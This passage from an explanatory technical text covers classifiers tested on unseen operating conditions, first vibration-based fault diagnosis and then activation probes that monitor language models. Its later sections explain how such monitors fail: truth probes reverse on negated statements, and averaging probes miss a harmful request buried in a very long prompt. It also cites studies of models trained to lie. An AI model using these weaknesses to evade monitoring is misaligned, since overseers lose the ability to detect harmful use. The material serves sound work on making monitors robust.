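In the test, the machine started at 2,000 rpm, slowed to 1,500, developed a fault at that speed and returned to 2,000. The researchers had trained the network with MLDG and compared two versions of it. The end-to-end version kept the final classifier from that training. The other kept only the earlier layers, which output 64 features, and fitted a new final classifier to those features and 100 random combinations of them. A single calculation, with a penalty on large weights, gave all of the new classifier's output weights.

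For a broken tooth, the new classifier averaged 95 per cent accuracy and the end-to-end network averaged 80 per cent. Both reached 100 per cent when the speed stayed at 1,000 rpm and the load changed between 15 and 20 Nm. Han and colleagues attribute the difference to speed, which changes the signal's frequencies, while load mainly changes its strength.

Both versions used the same features, so the 15-point gap must come from the final classifier. The researchers suggest that the original classifier fit the two training speeds too closely. Their plot of the features still showed separate groups for each speed, so MLDG had not removed information about speed. They did not train the same network without MLDG, so its contribution is unknown.

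Every test speed equals or lies between the two training speeds, so the result is evidence only about gradual changes inside that range. A test at 1,000 or 2,500 rpm could have turned out very differently.

### Speeds and loads beyond the range

Xia and colleagues did test speeds outside the training range. They recorded vibration, current and sound from eight electric motors, one healthy and seven with different faults, at four steady speeds under full load. They trained on three speeds and tested on the fourth. Their full method blends recordings as described above and separates features shared by all speeds from features specific to one. The plain network only joins the three kinds of signal. The table gives accuracy in per cent, where guessing would score 12.5.

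| Held-out speed (rpm) | Position | Distance to nearest training speed (rpm) | Plain network | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | Below the range | 600 | 37.0 | 57.0 |
| 1,800 | Inside | 600 | 68.1 | 82.8 |
| 2,400 | Inside | 300 | 83.0 | 96.2 |
| 2,700 | Above the range | 300 | 51.2 | 80.4 |

At speeds equally far from the nearest training speed, the full method was 26 points more accurate inside the training range than below it, and 16 points more accurate than above it. Position relative to the range evidently matters as well as distance, although the sample is small, with four speeds from one test rig.

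The full method's gains are much larger than any in DomainBed. This may be because changes in speed alter these signals in a more regular way than changes in scene alter photographs. The comparison was also less demanding, since Xia and colleagues report one learning rate and batch size, whereas DomainBed included a separate search for good settings for plain training.

In further tests they trained at 1,200, 1,800 and 2,400 rpm, then tested with the speed varying continuously between 1,200 and 2,400 rpm. Accuracy was about 93 per cent. When they held the speed at 1,800 rpm and varied the load from zero to full, accuracy was 99.97 per cent, and even the plain network reached 98.5 per cent. All the training recordings had been made at full load, so almost all of these loads were outside the training range. Accuracy stayed high because load had little effect on the features that identify the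 faults.

Changes in load did more harm in tests by Liu and colleagues. They trained on recordings from a gearbox running at 1,000 rpm with loads up to 15 Nm, then tested at 20, 15 and 5 Nm. A conventionally trained network was 94 to 100 per cent accurate at 5 Nm, depending on the fault, but only 73.5 per cent accurate at 20 Nm. Each test started at 20 Nm and the fault began halfway through, so the 20 Nm recordings were apparently all healthy. If so, the network raised false alarms on more than a quarter of them. At 15 Nm, the top of the training range, accuracy was 70 to 75 per cent.

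Their own method combines the gradual alignment described above with test-time adaptation. A frozen copy of the trained network labels new recordings, and a second copy learns from those labels. The second copy uses a recording only if the frozen copy's confidence exceeds 0.9 and its estimate of the load stays close to the average for the previous 50 recordings. Average accuracy on the gearbox rose from 81.5 to 91.8 per cent, while Tent, adapted to update all the weights, reached 81.8. On a motor, with training data recorded at up to 30 Nm, the average rose from 81.0 to 90.7 per cent. At 40 Nm, the conventional network recognised a voltage fault with 37 per cent accuracy and the new method with 72 per cent.

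In these comparisons, the original training and the adaptation both differ, so the results don't show how much each contributed. Like Tent, the new method can reinforce confident errors.

### The same bearing in training and test

Many near-perfect scores in fault diagnosis can be explained by overlap between the training and test data. Every bearing has small peculiarities, and in most public collections each bearing keeps one label throughout. If recordings of the same bearing appear in both training and test sets, a classifier can identify the bearing and output its label without learning anything about faults. Vieira, Bauler and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models*, call this bearing-level leakage.

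A review of 18 papers published in 2025 found that eight divided the recordings into training and test sets at random, nine divided them by operating condition, and one did not explain its division. Sixteen reported accuracies above 98 per cent. Holding out an operating condition does not prevent leakage between the training and test sets, because the same bearing usually runs under all the conditions. In earlier studies that moved whole bearings into the test set, accuracy fell from nearly 100 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent.

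Those drops may also occur because moving bearings into the test set leaves fewer for training. Vieira and colleagues therefore kept the trained classifier fixed and changed only the test recordings. In a simulation with 48 bearings, three features indicated a fault and averaged 1.5 in faulty bearings, while 48 other features each identified one bearing. All the features had random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The best rule predicts a fault when the three fault features average more than 0.75, and it is right 90.3 per cent of the time.

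Logistic regression scored above this limit when the test included bearings from training, which is possible only by recognising those bearings. On new bearings, a small decision tree did better than logistic regression once training included at least four bearings, but the leaky test had ranked logistic regression higher. Leakage can therefore lead a developer to choose the worse classifier as well as to overestimate its accuracy.

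The motor study has the same weakness, because each of its eight classes came from a single motor. The classifier's 99.97 per cent accuracy under changing load may come partly from recognising individual motors. Its 57 per cent accuracy at 1,200 rpm is more informative, because it is low even though leakage tends to raise scores. Accuracy on a new motor at that speed could be lower still.

### Holding out whole conditions

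To test whether a classifier works at unseen speeds, a developer should remove every recording at one speed before any other step, including computing scaling constants and choosing features. The developer should then repeat the experiment for each speed, from the lowest to the highest, and report every result, not just the average. The full method in the motor study averaged 79 per cent over the four held-out speeds but scored only 57 per cent at the lowest.

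Extreme conditions are harder to classify, even in easy tasks. DomainBed includes handwritten digits rotated by six angles from 0 to 75 degrees. Classifiers trained with the plain method were about 99 per cent accurate when the held-out angle was between two others, but 95.6 per cent accurate at 0 degrees and 96.7 per cent at 75, so the error rate was three to four times as high at the ends.

The test should also include machines or parts that were absent from training. A developer can test one trained classifier on known and new bearings, each at known speeds and at the new speed. Comparing the four scores separates the effect of speed from that of the individual bearing. A bearing recorded both before and after it became damaged is especially useful, because the classifier can't determine the label just by recognizing the bearing.

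The developer must not use data from the held-out speed to choose settings either, because that can inflate the score, as it did for IRM on Colored MNIST. One copy may do well at the new speed by luck, so the developer should also train several copies with different random seeds and compare them with a plain network tuned equally carefully.

A good result at 1,200 rpm supports using the classifier at that speed, but not at 600 rpm. To justify using it at 600 rpm, the developer needs recordings at that speed or a physical reason to expect the same rule to hold, such as the fixed number of impacts per turn.

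## Classifiers that read a language model's activations, from 2023

Classifiers that monitor language models need the same kind of test on held-out conditions, because many of them are trained on a narrow range of texts. For these classifiers, the operating values include a text's topic, wording and length.

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for every token. A probe is a small classifier that takes these activations as its input instead of the text. For a text of n tokens with activations x₁ to x_n at one chosen layer, a linear probe computes the score

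f = (1/n) Σ_j w · x_j + b

where training sets the weights w and the constant b. The probability of the positive class is 1/(1 + exp(−f)), so a score above 0 means that the probe considers this class more likely than not.

Developers want probes mainly because they are cheap to run. A company could have a second language model check every request for harmful content, but this might double its running costs. A probe uses activations that the first model has already computed, so it needs very little extra computation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language-model classifier. Google has since deployed such probes to flag requests for help with cyberattacks.

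### Truth and negation

Researchers hoped early on to detect false statements. *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) used true and false statements about six topics, such as animals and cities, to train and test a probe with several layers. The probe performed well on the sixth topic after training on the other five.

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt these probes for a larger model, LLaMA 30b, and tested them on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The table gives accuracy in per cent, as a range over three layers. About half the statements were true, so guessing would score 50.

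| Test statements | Probes trained without negations | Probes trained with some negations |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83 | – |
| Negated scientific facts | 37–41 | 53–60 |
| Companies | 72–77 | – |
| Negated companies | 43–56 | 57–63 |

For the second column of results, Levinstein and Herrmann added the original version of every test statement to the training data, along with negations from the other topic. This helped surprisingly little. But in the test on scientific facts, only 550 of more than 16,000 training statements were negated, so the negations had little influence on training.

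Levinstein and Herrmann suggested that the probes had learned a property that coincides with truth in the training data, such as "true and contains no negation" or "true and commonly believed". This would be a shortcut like those described in the previous section. Such shortcuts are hard to prevent because developers can label only statements whose truth is undisputed, and many other properties coincide with truth in those statements.

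A probe for "true and contains no negation", however, would call every negated statement false and so be right half the time. The probes were right only 37 per cent of the time, which means they often reversed the answer. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler offered an explanation in *Truth is Universal* (2024). They found that, in several families of language model, the direction that separates true from false statements is different when the statements contain a negation.

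For example, suppose an activation has two numbers. True statements without a negation are at (1, 1) and false ones at (−1, −1), while true negated statements are at (1, −1) and false ones at (−1, 1). If a positive score means "true", a probe with weights (1, 2) classifies the statements without negations correctly, with scores of 3 and −3, but gets the negated ones wrong, scoring the true one −1 and the false one 1. Weights of (2, 1) classify all four correctly. Since both sets of weights work on statements without negations, distinguishing between them requires training data that also includes negated statements.

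*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposes that transfer to negations depends more on the language model than on the probe. However, it counts any AUROC above 0.5 as successful transfer, a threshold far too low for a usable detector.

Levinstein and Herrmann also tested a method that needs no labels. It trains a probe so that the probabilities it gives to a statement and its negation add up to 1 and are far from 0.5. The probes met this condition almost perfectly, but their accuracy was only 50 to 57 per cent. At the last layer, they gave an average probability of 0.97 to statements without a negation and 0.04 to negated ones, so they had learned to detect the negation.

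Training data still limit such probes. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compared eight linear probes for truth, lies and deception and found that they differed mainly in their training data. A probe trained on bare factual statements could do poorly on chat conversations. *Did you lie?*, another recent study, trained 13 language models to lie. When models were prompted to lie, detectors based on activations worked better on the more capable ones, but all of these detectors did much worse when the lying came from training.

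### A short request in a long prompt

Text length is an unusually easy operating value to measure, because a system can always count the tokens. Kramár and colleagues trained their probes for Gemini 2.5 Flash on about 3,200 examples, nearly all of them short prompts. They then tested the probes on prompts close to Gemini's limit of about a million tokens, which they made by surrounding a request with code from public repositories. The linear probe missed 14 per cent of short attacks and 99 per cent of long ones.

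The loss occurs because the probe averages its scores over all tokens. Suppose one token in a prompt scores 20 and every other token scores −1. With 10 tokens, the average is (20 − 9)/10 = 1.1, and the probe flags the prompt. With 10,000 tokens, it is (20 − 9,999)/10,000 = −0.998, almost the same as a harmless prompt's average of −1.

This result depends on how the token scores are combined, a step known as pooling. An attention probe takes a weighted average and learns which tokens to weight more heavily. In the table, it is assumed to give the strong token 148 times the weight of an ordinary one.

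| Pooling | 10 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 1.1 | −1.0 |
| Attention-weighted average | 18.8 | −0.7 |
| Maximum | 20 | 20 |
| Highest average of any 10 neighbouring tokens | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Attention does not prevent the problem in long inputs. The strong token has 94 per cent of the total weight among 10 tokens but 1.5 per cent among 10,000, because the small weights of the other tokens add up.

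Taking the maximum avoids dilution but causes more false alarms as prompts get longer. If one harmless token in 100,000 scores 20, a harmless prompt of 10 tokens has a 0.01 per cent chance of containing one. The chance is about 10 per cent for 10,000 tokens and over 99.9 per cent for 900,000. Averaging within short windows reduces this risk. A single token with a score of 20 raises its window's average only to 1.1. Five neighbouring tokens with that score, which a harmful phrase might produce, raise it to 9.5. A threshold of 5 would separate these two cases at any prompt length.

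Kramár and colleagues tested all these approaches. Their MultiMax probe has several sets of weights and adds up the highest token score from each. Another probe computes an attention-weighted average over every window of ten tokens and takes the highest average. The table gives error rates as percentages.

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
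|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 13.7 | 99.1 | 0.5 |
| Attention probe | 10.0 | 87.9 | 0.0 |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 11.4 | 1.7 | 13.6 |
| MultiMax probe | 15.3 | 0.4 | 7.8 |
| Attention probe with windows | 8.6 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| Attention probe, trained on long prompts too | 9.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as the classifier | 8.6 | 6.1 | 0.7 |

The window probe performed almost as well as the attention probe trained on long prompts, although it was trained on none. Training on long prompts cost 22 times as much, because the activations for million-token prompts do not fit in the processors' memory. Taking the maximum can fail badly. A larger MultiMax probe caught every long attack but also flagged 82 per cent of long harmless prompts.

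An ordinary test would not have shown that these designs were needed. On public datasets whose training and test texts came from the same distribution, the plain attention probe had a median AUROC of 0.975, and versions with MultiMax pooling did slightly worse, at 0.969.

The long prompts were artificial, and all had a structure that suits probes using a maximum or a window, with one short request surrounded by unrelated code. The results may not carry over to a long document whose harmful purpose emerges gradually. Tests on conversations with several turns suggest the same limitation. The window probe missed 26 per cent of attacks that developed over a conversation, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14 per cent. The training data contained only 41 such conversations.

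Kramár and colleagues also combined a probe with a language model. Their system uses the probe's classification when its score is very high or very low and passes other prompts to the language model, much as Chow's rule refers doubtful inputs to a human. Passing on 8 per cent of prompts gave fewer errors than either classifier alone, although the uncertainty was large. This would not help a probe that averages over all tokens, because a diluted attack scores as low as a harmless prompt and so would not reach the language model. A length check would be more useful there, since it can send every prompt longer than the training examples to the language model.

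### Predicting errors on unfamiliar tasks

Probes can also predict whether a language model's answer is wrong. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained more than 2,000 such probes to find out why earlier studies disagreed about how well these probes generalise. They tested the probes on question answering and summarisation, making the training data steadily less like the test data.

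Their score measures how much the average quality of the answers improves as the answers the probe rates least reliable are removed. It is 1 for the best possible removal order and 0 for a random one. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B, using the design from Azaria and Mitchell. In leave-one-out training, the probe learns from a range of datasets that excludes the test dataset.

| Training data | Short answers, middle layer | Short answers, last layer | Long answers, middle layer |
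|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as the test | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.32 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | −0.12 | 0.07 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | −0.14 | 0.12 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.04 |

On short answers, the language model's probability for its own answer scored 0.57 without any training. The middle-layer probe beat this only on the dataset it was trained on. After a shift, only one of the 11 trained methods beat it, scoring 0.59 in the leave-one-out test. On long answers, the model's own probability was no better than chance, so a developer could not use it in place of a trained method.

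The choice of layer had little effect on familiar data but a large effect on a new task. More complex probe designs did not help much. Averaging over the answer's tokens was the most robust form of pooling, the opposite of the result for long prompts. This is probably because evidence about an answer's correctness is spread over its tokens, while a harmful request may occupy a tiny part of a prompt. Including the prompt's tokens in the average lowered the score on familiar data from 0.58 to 0.33.

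The probes failed on new datasets because the relation between activations and correctness changed, much as truth lies along a different direction in negated statements. The activations still contained the necessary information, since linear probes predicted errors well when Stacey and colleagues trained and tested them on each dataset separately. The change is concept shift where the two tasks' activations overlap; elsewhere, the new task lies outside the support of the training data. The remedy in both cases is labelled answers from the new task.

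Even a modest change of data can hurt a probe's performance. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), an ordinary probe trained on one set of mathematics problems had an AUROC of 0.63 on another set, although the language model was the same. Describing each activation by its similarity to a fixed set of reference examples raised the AUROC to 0.75, but the technique made almost no difference on a safety task.

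Stacey and colleagues' figures depend on how they judged correctness. They mainly used an automatic comparison with reference answers. By that measure, the middle-layer probe kept 56 per cent of its original score after training on several datasets from a different task, but it kept 71 per cent when a language model judged the answers. Changing the task also changed the subject, difficulty and answer length, so the study does not show which of these lowered the score.

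Their own remedy uses Mahalanobis distance to measure how far each input is from the training data, and relies more on the model's own probability as that distance grows. It scored 0.66 on familiar short answers and 0.57 after the larger shifts, where it had in effect stopped using the probe.

### A probe that kept its advantage

*Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, September 2026) reported a more encouraging result on an artificial task. Each prompt pairs eight nouns with eight actions, such as "baker: sweep", adds irrelevant text and then names one of the nouns. The language model has to give the matching action as a single token.

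To find errors, their probe reads the action from the activation at the last token and compares it with the model's answer. If the probe gives "sweep" a probability of 0.9, the score is 0.9 when the model also answers "sweep" and −0.9 when it answers anything else. The comparison is needed because the probe's confidence alone was no better at finding errors than the model's own confidence.

Ravulapalli and colleagues trained the probe once, froze it, and tested it on six language models under changed conditions. The table gives the probe's average advantage in AUROC over the model's confidence, calculated from their results for each model.

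| Condition | Advantage |
|---|---|
| No shift | +0.12 |
| New nouns and actions | +0.11 |
| New irrelevant prose | +0.10 |
| New amount of interference | +0.09 |
| New words and new prose | +0.07 |
| New amount and new prose | +0.07 |

The mean advantage across the three single shifts was +0.10, and it was positive for every model. When two shifts occurred together, the advantage was negative for one of the six models, at −0.08 and −0.15.

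The main difference from Stacey and colleagues' study is that the model always had the same task, retrieving an action from a list. The activation at the last token therefore probably kept much the same relation to the correct answer. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, found similar transfer for another fixed operation, reassembling a word from its pieces. Their linear probe predicted success with an AUROC of 0.94 on isolated words and 0.97 on natural text.

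The two studies also measured different things. Stacey and colleagues reported how well a probe ranked answers, while Ravulapalli and colleagues reported the probe's lead over the model's confidence. That lead can stay the same while both the probe and the confidence measure get worse. Confidence was a fairly weak baseline. Without any shift, the probe's lead over the entropy of the model's output was only 0.025 across 16 models, too small to distinguish from zero. The tests under shift did not compare the probe with entropy.
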